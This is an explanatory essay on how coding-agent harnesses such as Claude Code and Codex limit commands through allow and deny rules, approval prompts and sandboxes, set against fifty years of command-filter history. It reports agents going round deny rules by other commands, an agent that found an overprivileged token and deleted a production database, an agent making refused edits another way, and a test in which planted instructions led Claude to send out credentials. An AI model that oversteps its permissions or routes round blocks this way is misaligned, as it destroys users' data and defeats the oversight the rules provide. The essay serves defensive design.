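Most code that agents write is probably as plain as what people write, and the model can rewrite a refused script in a simpler form, as it can a refused shell command. A harness could also require small one-off scripts to use a restricted language without open-ended loops. A checker could then always correctly determine whether a script deletes files, because Rice's theorem would no longer apply. This approach is promising for a script that renames some files, but it would not work for the project's own test suite, which developers have already written in a general-purpose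 language with hundreds of libraries.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a command that matches an allow rule runs without review by a second model, called the classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, many users had set up broad rules for convenience, and keeping them would have let the commands most capable of causing damage run without that review. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code therefore sets aside rules known to permit arbitrary code, including rules for the whole shell, for interpreters such as `python`, `node` and `ruby` followed by a star, and for the run commands of package managers. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, stay in force.

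Anthropic bases the list of suspended rules on how people use the product and concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". Whether a program can be made to carry out instructions from elsewhere depends on its behaviour, which cannot be determined from its name. Developers also keep releasing new programs and adding such features to old ones, so more effort would lengthen the list without completing it.

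With the broad rules set aside, a command like `python report.py` goes to the classifier, which is instructed to judge what the command will really do. If the agent wrote `report.py` earlier in the session, the classifier is supposed to evaluate the file's contents, which it can see in the tool call that wrote the file. It doesn't see the results of tool calls, so it can't see the contents of a file that the agent has only read, or of one that came from a colleague, like the reset script in Ana's project.

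## Fifty years of incomplete command filters

Anthropic admits that its list of suspended rules will never be complete. Since the 1970s, engineers' lists of files, characters and programs for a computer to refuse have also repeatedly left something out. Some of the methods that replaced these lists work very well, but the most successful assume that a programmer wrote the command and a stranger supplied only part of it.

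### Permission rather than exclusion

In the 1970s, people often shared one large computer, and its operating system had to stop them from reading or changing each other's files. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight principles for designing such protection. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to base access decisions "on permission rather than exclusion", an idea they credit to E. Glaser in 1965. Nobody has access unless the system has a stated reason to grant it. Engineers now usually call this policy default deny and its opposite default permit.

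A large system always contains some files that nobody has thought about carefully, and default deny keeps these closed. It also makes mistakes easier to notice. Someone mistakenly left off a list of permitted users can't open a file and soon complains, but if they are left off a list of excluded users, they keep access they shouldn't have and nobody notices in normal use. A typo in an agent's deny rule can go unnoticed for the same reason.

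Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If someone's authority changes, the system has to update every remembered result. A rule that a user creates by choosing not to be asked again is one such result. In the example of Ana's booking website, though, the command had come to do something else while everyone's authority stayed the same. The 1975 principle doesn't cover that case.

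The lists of 1975 named objects, such as files, and the system checked each attempt to use one. An agent's allowlist names command texts instead. Default deny blocks commands the developer forgot to list, but it doesn't help when a listed entry is broader than it looks. A developer who allows only `python *` is strictly following default deny and still permits nearly everything.

### The character missing from two lists

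In the mid-1990s, web servers used small programs called CGI scripts to handle forms. Many of these scripts inserted what a visitor typed into a command and passed it to a shell. Since a shell treats some characters as instructions, a visitor could use them to make the server run other commands. Programmers tried to prevent this by removing or neutralising those characters first.

On 5 February 1996, Jennifer Myers told the security mailing list Bugtraq that a set of published guidelines, which named 20 characters to remove, had omitted the line break. A line break ends one shell command and starts another, just as a semicolon does. She suggested adding it to the list. Andersen (1996) replied the same day, agreeing that this would fix the particular hole but saying he thought it repeated the underlying mistake. He preferred to list the characters a script should accept and remove all others,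 and cited the adage "deny everything not expressly permitted".

Five weeks later, Australia's computer emergency team reported the same omission in software that many sites had already installed. CERT/CC (1996), the American coordination centre for such reports, reprinted the warning. Two popular web servers, NCSA's and Apache, came with sample code that included a function for neutralising special characters. Its list also had 20 characters, 16 of them the same as in the guidelines, and it too omitted the line break. Attackers were already exploiting the gap, which let them read files and run commands with the web server's privileges.

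CERT/CC advised sites to remove any affected program they didn't need. For the rest, it offered either a patch that added the missing character to the list or a rewrite that avoided calling the shell, which it described as more secure. The advisory originally stated that the flaw was in the scripts and not in the server. In April, NASA's incident team reported that a second file, which developers used to build the server itself, contained an identical copy of the function.

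By November 1997, the advice had shifted from blocking individual missed characters to changing the filtering method. CERT/CC's *Sanitizing User-Supplied Data in CGI Scripts* (1997) calls removing particular characters "common but inadvisable", because the programmer has to predict every possible input. It recommends listing the acceptable characters and replacing everything else with an underscore. The sample code accepts 66 characters: the unaccented letters, the digits and four punctuation marks. It would change the name Mary O'Brian to `Mary_O_Brian`, which is incorrect but can't start a command.

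Bacon (1997) pointed out a day after this sample code's release that the first version mistakenly let through the backslash and both square brackets, because its author had misunderstood how the programming language Perl treats quotation marks. CERT/CC corrected the code the next day, according to the advisory's revision history. So a mistake in an allowlist can also let too much through, and Saltzer and Schroeder claimed only that such mistakes *tend* to be safe. But this mistake was fairly easy to find, since anyone could compare the characters the code accepted with the short list its author intended. To check a list of dangerous characters, a reader would have to know everything a shell might treat as an instruction.

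CERT/CC observed that the valid inputs to a script usually form a predictable set of manageable size. An email address, for example, needs only a few kinds of character. A coding agent has no such set, and its ordinary commands contain the quotation marks, redirections and separators that the scripts of 1996 tried to remove.

### Subtracting commands from "all"

Sudo is a program on Linux, macOS and similar systems that lets a permitted user run commands with someone else's rights, usually those of the all-powerful administrator account, root. An administrator writes rules that determine who may run what. In these rules, `ALL` can stand for every command and an exclamation mark takes commands away again. The sudo manual gives this example:

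```
bill ALL = ALL, !SU, !SHELLS
```

On every machine, Bill may run every command except those in two groups, one for switching to another account and one for starting a shell. The administrator presumably wants Bill to work one command at a time, so that sudo can check and record each one. According to the manual, excluding commands this way is "generally not effective", and administrators should treat the result as "advisory at best". The rule identifies a program by its name and location, neither of which determines what the program does. Bill can also still run everything else, including programs that can start other programs and any program he writes himself.

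Sudo's developers have known this for decades. An early edition of the manual warned that exclusions don't hold for users who may run everything. Long (2002), an IBM employee, found the same advice in a separate security document and asked the sudo mailing list how else to write such a rule. The manual's June 2025 edition still has the warning, and sudo still lets administrators exclude commands with an exclamation mark. One of the manual's sample rules lets a user run every program in a folder except the shells. Such a rule may still be useful for telling an honest colleague what not to do, and the manual suggests backing it up with company policy.

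A list of permitted commands avoids this problem, but its rules can still permit more than intended. In one of the manual's examples, a rule ending in a star is meant to let operators read a particular set of log files. The star also matches spaces, as it does in Claude Code, so operators can read other files by adding their names to the command. The manual recommends a stricter pattern that accepts only one file name without spaces.

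Sudo's developers have also added checks that don't rely on the wording of the command. An administrator can store a digest, a kind of fingerprint, of an approved script. In the manual's example, an operator is allowed to run a backup script as root but can also edit the folder that contains it. If anyone changes the script, its digest no longer matches and sudo refuses to run it. Like a fingerprint of `package.json`, the digest doesn't change when someone edits other files the script uses.

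Editing files is a harder case, because many text editors can start other programs. A user who may run an editor as root can therefore run those programs as root. Sudo offers a command, `sudoedit`, that makes a temporary copy of the file, opens the copy in an editor with the user's ordinary rights, and then updates the original. The administrator can permit changes to one file without letting the user run the editor as root, so the editor's ability to start other programs matters much less.

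### Enumerating badness

Marcus Ranum, who had developed firewalls in the 1990s, made the general case against such lists in his essay *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), which lists default permit first and "enumerating badness" second. Early firewalls, which filter traffic between networks, blocked a few services known to be risky and let everything else through. Whenever somebody found a flaw in another service, administrators had to decide whether to block it too, and hope to do so before an attack.

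Ranum's best argument is that it would be far easier to list the 30 or so legitimate programs on his own computer, and let nothing else run, than to list the viruses. A typical antivirus program of the time recognised more than 75,000 of them. The list of viruses also grew by hundreds a month, while his list of programs grew only when he wanted a new one. He had used the same approach for a bank's website. Only requests that matched a complete list of correctly formed web addresses reached the real site, and all others went to a separate server with very limited functions. By his account the site held up well, though he gives no figures.

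Ranum's critics thought that this would be unmanageable in a large organisation. One of them, replying on the Dailydave mailing list, imagined a company with 1,000 users and 1,000 programs, and argued that only default permit could scale because the alternative was to maintain a table with a million entries. That figure is too pessimistic, because administrators can group people and programs. Ten kinds of job and twenty sets of programs need only 200 entries. Sudo's rules work this way, with one line that lets all secretaries manage printers and user accounts.

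Ranum counts each program as one thing to approve, which is a problem for agents. This way of counting was reasonable for software that a person opened from a menu, but a developer's 30 programs might include a shell and Python, which can run arbitrary code.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, has numbered entries for the errors in this history:

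| Weakness | What the program tries to control | What gets past it | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-184, incomplete list of disallowed inputs | Input that matches a list of bad values | A bad value that nobody listed | A list of acceptable values |
| CWE-78, OS command injection | Input that becomes part of a shell command | Characters that the shell treats as instructions | Starting the program without a shell |
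| CWE-88, argument injection | Input that becomes an argument of a program | A value that the program takes for an option | Marking where the options end |

The 1996 web server flaw falls under both CWE-184 and CWE-78. CWE-88 is less familiar because it can occur without a shell. Many programs treat any argument starting with a hyphen as an option, which is why Claude Code prompts the user about some unquoted file patterns.

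### Input that changes the structure of a command

Programs that build database queries had the same problem as scripts that called a shell. A web shop might take a price from a form and insert it into a query in SQL, the usual database language. Programmers again tried to filter out dangerous characters, particularly the quotation marks that enclose text in SQL. Su and Wassermann (2006), in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, point out that a ban on single quotes rejects names such as O'Brian and still lets attackers inject commands where a query expects a number, because numbers in SQL have no quotes around them.

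They argued that these filters examined the input in isolation, when what mattered was its role in the finished query. That role is visible in a parse tree, which shows how the parts of a query fit together. Suppose a bookshop's website builds this query, in which the programmer wrote everything except the number:

```sql
SELECT title FROM books WHERE price < 20
```

The condition after `WHERE` has this tree:

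```
condition
├── price
├── <
└── value
    └── 20                  (input)
```

The input fills one branch, labelled "value", and that branch contains nothing else. Now suppose a customer who wants only books that the shop has in stock types `20 AND stock > 0` into the price field. The query is still valid SQL, but its tree is different:

```
both conditions
├── condition
│   ├── price
│   ├── <
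│   └── value
│       └── 20              (input)
├── AND                     (input)
└── condition               (input)
    ├── stock
    ├── >
    └── value
        └── 0
```

No branch now contains all of the input and nothing else. Part of the input is a value inside the programmer's condition, and the rest adds a second condition beside it. The programmer intended to let the customer change only a value, but the customer has also changed the structure of the query.

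Su and Wassermann turn this into a definition. An application builds a query q by joining constant strings, which the programmer wrote, with inputs i₁, …, iₙ, each of which may first go through a filter f₁, …, fₙ. The query is an injection attack if

1. q has a valid parse tree, and
2. for at least one k, the filtered input fₖ(iₖ) appears in q, but no permitted node of the tree has exactly that input beneath it.

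The first condition excludes queries that the database would reject anyway. In the second, the programmer decides which kinds of node to permit. Most applications need only values, but Bugzilla, a bug tracker, lets users save whole search conditions, so its developers would have to permit those too.

The definition doesn't mention harm. The customer's extra condition counts as an attack even though it only shortens the list of books. A query that the programmer wrote to delete an important table is not an injection, however much damage it does. Su and Wassermann assume that the constant parts of a query express what the programmer wanted. They consider this reasonable because programmers rarely state their intentions formally in any other way.

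They also built a checker, SQLCheck, which marks the beginning and end of each input and tracks the marks into the finished query. It then parses the query with a grammar that permits the marks only around allowed kinds of node, and blocks the query if parsing fails. In tests on real web applications, SQLCheck stopped every attack, let every legitimate query through, and added about 3 milliseconds per query. Many of the test inputs came from an independent research group. A list of characters could not do nearly as well, because it doesn't check the query's structure as SQLCheck does. But SQLCheck's grammar has to match the database's, or SQLCheck and the database may parse a query differently.

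### Placeholders and argument lists

A simpler method removes the need for a checker. In a parameterised query, the programmer writes a placeholder where the input will go:

```sql
SELECT title FROM books WHERE price < ?
```

The database parses this text first and builds the tree, with an empty place for one value. The program then supplies the customer's input separately. If the customer types `20 AND stock > 0`, the database either returns an error because this isn't a number or compares the price with it as a piece of text. The input can't add a branch because the database has already built the tree.

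A filter has to act before the database parses the query, so its author must predict what the parser will do with every input. Placeholders remove the need for that prediction. Programmers no longer need a list of dangerous characters, and names like Mary O'Brian can keep their apostrophes. However, a placeholder can normally stand only for a value, not for the name of a table or column. If customers can choose how to sort the books, the programmer has to select the column from a fixed list, but that list is short and easy to complete.

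Programs can start other programs in much the same way. Suppose a Python script counts the lines in a file that a visitor has named. The script could join the name to the text `wc -l` and give the result to a shell, which was the mistake of the 1990s. Or it could pass a list:

```python
subprocess.run(["wc", "-l", filename])
```

Python asks the operating system to start `wc` with exactly these arguments, and no shell interprets them. If the name contains a space, a semicolon or a line break, `wc` looks for a file with that name. In 1996, CERT/CC preferred this kind of rewriting to a longer list. `wc` can still mistake a name that begins with a hyphen for an option, which is the problem described in CWE-88. To prevent this, the programmer can put `--`, which by convention marks the end of the options, before the file name.

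These methods prevent an entire kind of error wherever programmers use them, but many programmers kept joining strings. SQL injection accounted for 14% of the flaws recorded in the main public catalogue in 2006, although Java's standard database library had supported parameterised queries since the 1990s.

### Who writes an agent's command

A parameterised query protects a web application by sending trusted code and untrusted data separately. An agent's shell command has no trusted part to separate, because the model, which the harness is checking, writes all of it, including the program's name, the options and the values.

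In Su and Wassermann's definition, an agent's command that the model supplies entirely, with no constant strings, is q = i₁. Whether it is an injection then depends entirely on which nodes the policy permits. If the policy permits a complete command, the root of the tree is a permitted node with exactly the input beneath it, so no command is ever an injection. If the policy permits only values, every complete command is an injection, including `git status`. A policy in between, which permits some kinds of command and not others, is an allowlist.

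Passing a command as an argument list only prevents a shell from rewriting it. If the agent runs `["git", "push"]`, git still uploads the developer's commits.

Sudo is a closer precedent. A sudo user, like the model, chooses the whole command, and sudo has to judge it from a set of rules. An employer can at least discipline a user who ignores a restriction that sudo can't enforce. An agent can't be disciplined this way, although in ordinary work it usually isn't trying to get around restrictions. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) examined 1,709 denylists for agents. For each of seven file operations, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists meant to block it still allowed it through another command. The code editor Cursor may have withdrawn its denylist, but this is unconfirmed, because the forum thread *Lack of denylist will bite someone sooner or later* contains complaints from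 users, not an announcement by the company.

The older remedies do apply when an agent's command contains text from somebody else. Suppose an agent fixes a bug and commits the fix with the bug report's title as the message. The model is now in the programmer's position, handling a stranger's data. If it pastes the title into a shell command, the shell may treat some of the characters as instructions, as it did with web forms in 1996. A harness can avoid this by passing the message to git as a separate argument. A developer can go further and write the command in advance, as in narrow typed tools, so that the model fills in only a few values and the command again has a constant part that the model didn't write.

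## What simple rules do well, and what narrow rules cost

Despite this history, most harnesses still come with text rules. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared six major harnesses and found default rules for shell commands in all but Cursor, ranging from 10 rules in OpenCode to about 150 in Claude Code. The companies that make these harnesses describe the weaknesses of text rules in their own documentation, so they presumably have reasons for keeping them.

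### Why harnesses keep text rules

Comparing a line of text with a few hundred patterns takes almost no time and needs no call to a model. Anthropic reports that even in Claude Code's auto mode, most actions never reach the classifier because some kind of allow rule has already approved them.

People can also read a rule, argue about it and correct it. In Claude Code, the command `/permissions` lists every rule and the file it comes from, so a developer can find the rule that caused a refusal. A team that keeps its rules in git can see who widened one and when. OpenAI's Codex lets the author of a rule add a written reason, and it has a command that shows which rules match a given command and what the decision would be. OpenAI's sample rule lists three commands that it should match and one reworded version that it doesn't, so readers can see where the rule stops applying.

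This advantage shrinks as the number of rules grows. Zhong and colleagues counted 120 default rules in Codex, supported by 4,700 lines of code, and 122 in Visual Studio Code's Copilot, supported by 5,600. A user can check five rules of their own in a minute, but hardly anyone will check default sets this large.

Rules also keep working when the model ignores or loses its instructions. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 38 of them, the model had ignored an explicit instruction. In 28, the instruction was no longer part of the model's input, because the harness had shortened the record of a long session. A permission rule is stored in a settings file outside that record, so the harness keeps applying it however long the session runs.

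### Preventing accidents and guaranteeing a limit

According to Anthropic's documentation, a deny or ask rule catches a command in the form that Claude normally writes, but it "isn't a security boundary around the program". Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, the guide for agents in Visual Studio Code, describes automatic approval of terminal commands as a "best-effort convenience". A rule that covers the usual wording of a command can catch many of an agent's ordinary mistakes, but it would have to cover every wording to guarantee that something never happens.

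A little arithmetic shows how far apart these jobs are. Suppose an agent is about to delete the wrong files by mistake, and that it writes the command in form i with probability pᵢ. Let C be the set of forms that the deny rules match. The share of these accidents that the rules stop is

Σ pᵢ, summed over the forms i in C.

If an agent uses `rm` for nine out of ten accidental deletions, a single rule for `rm` stops 90% of them, so the rule is well worth adding. But if someone has planted instructions for the agent in a web page and is looking for a way to delete files that the rules don't cover, it no longer matters how often the agent normally uses `rm`. The rules then work only if they cover every way to delete files.

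Chen and Lin's study of denylists found that most lists left another command available for the operation they were meant to block. Those lists therefore can't guarantee that an agent won't perform the operation, but the study doesn't show how many accidents they would have stopped. That depends on how often agents use each command, which can't be determined from the text of a list.

Most publicly reported harm seems to be accidental. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) studied incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and found no attacker in 62 of the 72 that had caused real harm. Zhong and colleagues attributed 130 of their 290 reports at least partly to an action that didn't match what the user wanted, and 21 to planted instructions. Public reports are not a random sample, and successful attackers have reason to keep quiet,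 so the true share of attacks may be higher.

A simple rule can catch some of these accidents. In one of Zhong and colleagues' reports, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`, and the shell replaced the tilde with the path of the user's home folder. Visual Studio Code asks by default before running `rm`, which gives the user a chance to notice such a mistake.

Other accidents are harder to foresee. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compares the DataTalks.Club deletion with one at the company PocketOS two months later. The PocketOS agent was working on a test system when its credentials failed. It found a token with far too much access in an unrelated file, and deleted the storage that held the production database and its backups. A deny rule for the DataTalks.Club deletion could have named `terraform destroy`, but to write one for PocketOS, somebody would have had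 to guess that the agent would find the token and delete the storage.

A harmful command may also look ordinary. Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents on isolated systems, each with a control version that lacked only the supposed cause. In one of these incidents, the coding agent of Replit, an online programming service, deleted a company's live database. In the rebuilt version, the project's tests used the live database, and current models wiped it in about half of the sessions by running those tests. In the control version, where the tests used a temporary database, the data stayed intact in all 15 sessions. No sensible denylist includes the command that runs the tests. So the 62 incidents without an attacker show that preventing accidents matters, but they don't show that text rules would have prevented most of them.

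The arithmetic above also assumes that an agent gives up when the harness refuses a command. But it may try another form of the command, and an honest mistake can then get past the rules much as an attack would. Harnesses explain refusals to discourage this. OpenAI recommends that a rule forbidding a command suggest an alternative, and a Claude Code user who refuses a command can attach a comment, which the harness passes to the model as the reason. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives figures on how much this helps.

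### What each kind of list lets through

If a developer installs a new program tomorrow, a denylist will let it run without a check, while an allowlist will stop it until somebody approves it. But an allowlist trusts everything that a listed program can do within the pattern, including functions that the program's developers add later. As a result, the same mistake in writing a rule has opposite consequences in the two lists:

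| | Rule too narrow | Rule too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Denylist | A harmful command runs, and nobody gets a message | The harness refuses a harmless command |
| Allowlist | The harness asks about a harmless command | A harmful command runs, and nobody gets a message |

With both allow and deny lists, people are interrupted when a rule stops a harmless command, but they get no warning when it lets a harmful one run. So they narrow deny rules that block their work and widen allow rules when they keep getting approval prompts. Each change makes it a little more likely that a harmful command will run, and nothing prompts people to tighten the rules until something goes wrong.

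### One git command under three rules

The command `git stash` sets a developer's uncommitted edits aside so that they can return to them later, and an agent might use it before switching to another version of the project. Suppose a developer is tired of approving it. They could allow the exact command with `Bash(git stash)`, the whole subcommand with `Bash(git stash *)`, or the whole program with `Bash(git *)`. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the three rules would treat five commands as follows:

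| Command | What it does | `git stash` | `git stash *` | `git *` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git stash` | Sets uncommitted edits aside | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| `git stash push -m "Search page"` | Does the same and adds a label | Asks | Runs | Runs |
| `git stash pop` | Brings the latest edits back | Asks | Runs | Runs |
| `git stash clear` | Deletes all the edits set aside | Asks | Runs | Runs |
| `git push` | Uploads recorded versions | Asks | Asks | Runs |

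The exact rule allows only one specific command. It is the safest of the three, but it lets the agent stash edits without letting it restore them, which is the natural next step. The subcommand rule fixes this and still requires the agent to ask before uploading. However, it also allows other `stash` operations, including one that deletes the edits the developer wanted to keep. The whole-program rule allows everything git can do.

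A developer could keep the subcommand rule and add ask rules for `git stash clear` and `git stash drop *`, which deletes one set of edits. Claude Code checks ask rules before allow rules, so this would work well for commands written in the usual way. But the ask rules form a small denylist inside an allowlist, so the developer has to know which `stash` commands delete edits.

A developer can allow some git subcommands and not others, but an interpreter such as `python` has no subcommands that describe what it will do. An agent often gives it a different program each time, so an exact rule would rarely match twice. The developer can either answer a permission prompt for almost every run or allow `python *`.

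### From narrow rules to routine approval

Someone has to decide whether to allow each command that a narrow rule doesn't cover. Anthropic's March 2026 announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, says that users couldn't start a large task and walk away under the default settings at the time, because Claude Code asked before every shell command and file change. If nobody is there to answer, the work may fail. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode rejects every request for approval when it runs unattended.

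When people are present to answer permission prompts, they nearly always accept them. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic collected both figures from its own product and published them while promoting an alternative to prompts. It doesn't explain how it counted, so the increase may not reflect a change in behaviour.

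You also can't tell from an approval rate whether anyone reads the prompts. Suppose that 10 prompts in 1,000 concern a harmful command. A careful user who refuses exactly those ten has an approval rate of 99%. A careless user who refuses 30 prompts at random has a rate of 97%, and on average stops 0.3 of the ten harmful commands. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This comparison is a little more informative, but people may simply have stronger opinions about plans. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more direct evidence, because it measured how many noticed a dangerous command.

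Developers' own accounts suggest that many do stop reading approval requests closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues at North Carolina State University and the University of Oklahoma surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They asked about seven types of action, such as running privileged commands or reading secrets, and 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the proportion ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

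Among respondents who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%), even after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about the risk evidently isn't enough to make people read the prompts, although the survey data don't show why the informed group was less careful. The respondents were not a representative sample, and they reported their own habits, which people tend to describe favorably.

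For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default (some chose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that the prompts defeated the purpose of using an agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

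However, users' attention doesn't fade equally for all requests. In the same survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. This suggests that developers should treat a user's attention as a limited resource. A rule that lets harmless commands run without asking may improve safety beyond the commands it covers, because the user sees fewer prompts and has more reason to read each one.

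One experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve or reject each action. Another wrote rules in advance for four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. But the group with rules approved 67% of the excessive actions it was asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action.

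The rules gave so little protection partly because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "never" rules blocked 31 excessive actions without interrupting anyone, so firm rules worked when people were willing to write them. Yan's participants were not programmers, and their sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which is too short to learn much about habits that develop over months. Still, the result shows that fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better answers.

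### How users' own rules grow

Users who are tired of prompts can also write broad rules. According to Anthropic's usage data for June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow rule for the shell. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as `python` or `node`, which it considers practically the same thing.

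Anthropic doesn't make clear which users these two percentages are based on. If they are shares of all active users, 48 of the 49.5 percentage points are users with broad rules, and almost nobody who writes a rule keeps it narrow. If they are shares of only the users with a rule, about half of those users, or 24% of all active users, have a broad one. Either way, many people have an allowlist that permits nearly everything. Anthropic also reports that the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

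In the same data, Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either switched off permission checks or chosen not to be asked again about a shell command. This figure combines a reckless decision with a sensible one, since choosing not to be asked again about `npm test` creates the kind of narrow rule that Anthropic recommends. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, which is harder to excuse.

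Even a sensible approval can last longer than the user intended. When a user chooses not to be asked again about a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule for all future sessions in that project, though the user may have been thinking only of the next hour's work. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may just be tired of answering. *How Agents Ask for Permission (2026)*, a review of permission systems, warns that relying on users' approval makes them more likely to ignore warnings or grant too much.

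### A deny rule for the wrong folder

A narrow rule can also fail because its author has misunderstood what it covers. Bell Main (2026), in *Claude Code deny rules*, describes a mistake of this kind in a training project on secure software development. The project had two repositories, which are folders whose history git records. One held the code and the other held the lessons, and each contained a folder called `content`. To stop the agent from editing that folder in the code repository, the project's settings there included this deny rule:

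```
Edit(./content/**)
```

In Claude Code, a path that begins with `./` starts from the current folder, not from the folder that holds the settings file. Bell Main's session began in the code repository and then moved to the lessons. The rule then blocked edits to the lessons, which were the session's only purpose, and stopped protecting the folder it was written for. A rule against reading the code repository's `.env` file also began with `./`, so that file lost its protection.

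Only the unwanted refusals were visible, and Bell Main at first wrongly assumed that the deliberately insecure examples in the lessons had triggered a content filter. She told the agent to loosen the rule. Meanwhile, the agent had made the refused edits another way, and told her it had. It later traced the refusals to the settings in the code repository.

Removing the dot seems likely to fix the rule, because a path in the project's settings that begins with `/` starts from the session's primary working directory, which normally stays the same when the agent changes folders. But Bell Main's trouble had come from a session that started in one place and worked in another, so she planned to test the new rule rather than rely on her reading of the documentation. She would start a fresh session from the top of the repository, from a subfolder and from the other repository. Sample commands like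 those in a Codex rule would not have been enough, because the pattern was correct for the folder its author had in mind. In the meantime, she kept the session in the code repository and had the agent refer to the lessons by their full path, though it still changed folders once mid-task.

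## Limiting effects through the operating system and narrower tools

In Bell Main's session, a deny rule blocked Claude Code's editing tool, so the agent made the same edits another way. Anthropic documents that rules about reading and editing files cover the built-in file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises, such as `cat` and `sed`, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. To open a file or contact another computer, however, all of these have to go through the operating system, which can block them.

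### One blocked write

Suppose Ana runs Claude Code on Linux with its sandbox switched on. One of her project's tests saves a report to `/home/ana/reports/results.txt`, which is outside the project folder. The agent runs `npm test`, and the following happens:

1. Claude Code starts the shell through bubblewrap, a Linux sandboxing program. Bubblewrap gives the shell its own view of the file system, in which only the project folder and a temporary folder are writable.
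2. The shell starts npm, and npm starts the test program. Each new process inherits the same view.
3. The test program tries to open `results.txt` for writing. It can't reach the disk directly, so it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system.
4. The kernel follows the path to the file's real location, including any links along the way, and finds that this part of the file system is read-only for the process.
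5. The kernel returns the error "Read-only file system" and leaves the file unchanged.
6. The test program reports the error. Claude Code passes it to the model, which may ask to run the command again outside the sandbox.

The kernel doesn't use the command text, `npm test`, to decide whether to allow the write. The result would be the same if a Makefile, a git hook or a script written a minute earlier had attempted it. Rice's theorem isn't an obstacle because the kernel checks each write when the program attempts it and doesn't have to predict what the program will do.

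### The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex both rely on bubblewrap on Linux and on Seatbelt, a framework built into macOS. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the limits cover any script or program that a command starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* likewise lists git, package managers and test runners among the programs that inherit Codex's limits. The two products differ more in their defaults:

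| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first use | Off | On |
| Windows | Only inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment | OpenAI's own sandbox, or the Linux one inside WSL2 |
| Built-in file tools | Outside the sandbox, under permission rules | Inside the limits |
| Network | No domains allowed at first, and a question about each new one | Off |
| Sandbox program missing on Linux | Commands run without a sandbox, unless the user has changed a setting | Codex gives a warning and tries a bundled replacement |

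A command in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy, a program that runs outside the sandbox and checks the requested hostname against a list. Programs that can't use a proxy have no network access.

The sandbox limits writing much more than reading. By default, a sandboxed command can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, and Anthropic leaves users to list the ones they want to protect. Inside the project folder, the sandbox still blocks changes to git hooks and Claude Code's own settings. Otherwise, a command could edit the settings and give later commands more access.

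These limits apply even when the user requests an action and the model tries to carry it out. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude instructions that included sending out credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would have prevented this, because the instructions came from the user and nothing about them looked unusual.

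### Which policies a monitor can enforce

A sandbox is a kind of run-time monitor, a mechanism that follows a program step by step and stops it before a forbidden step. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies such a mechanism can enforce. Let σ be one run of a program, a sequence of steps that may be infinite, and let p(σ) mean that the run is acceptable. A monitor can enforce the policy only if all three of these conditions hold:

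1. The policy judges each run by itself. A program satisfies the policy exactly when p(σ) is true for every run σ.
2. A violation is permanent. If p(τ) is false for a partial run τ, it is false for every continuation of τ.
3. A violation shows up after finitely many steps. If p(σ) is false, then p is already false for some finite beginning of σ.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Informally, they require that some bad thing never happens. An example is "Never write outside the project folder." Once a program writes elsewhere, that run has broken the policy, whatever the program does later.

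A policy about information flow fails the first condition. If a program reads a password and then sends the number 7 to another computer, whether the 7 reveals anything about the password depends on what the program would have sent if the password had been different. The monitor can't check this because it observes only one run. A policy that the agent must eventually restart every server it stops fails the third condition, because however long a server has been down, the agent might still restart it. A monitor also can't make an agent finish an upgrade, though it can stop the agent partway through.

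Monitors can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter policy. Switching off the network stops a program from sending out the password, but also from downloading a library. Schneider gives a less drastic example, in which a program may send messages only until it reads a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. This policy still blocks harmless messages, but fewer than switching off the network does.

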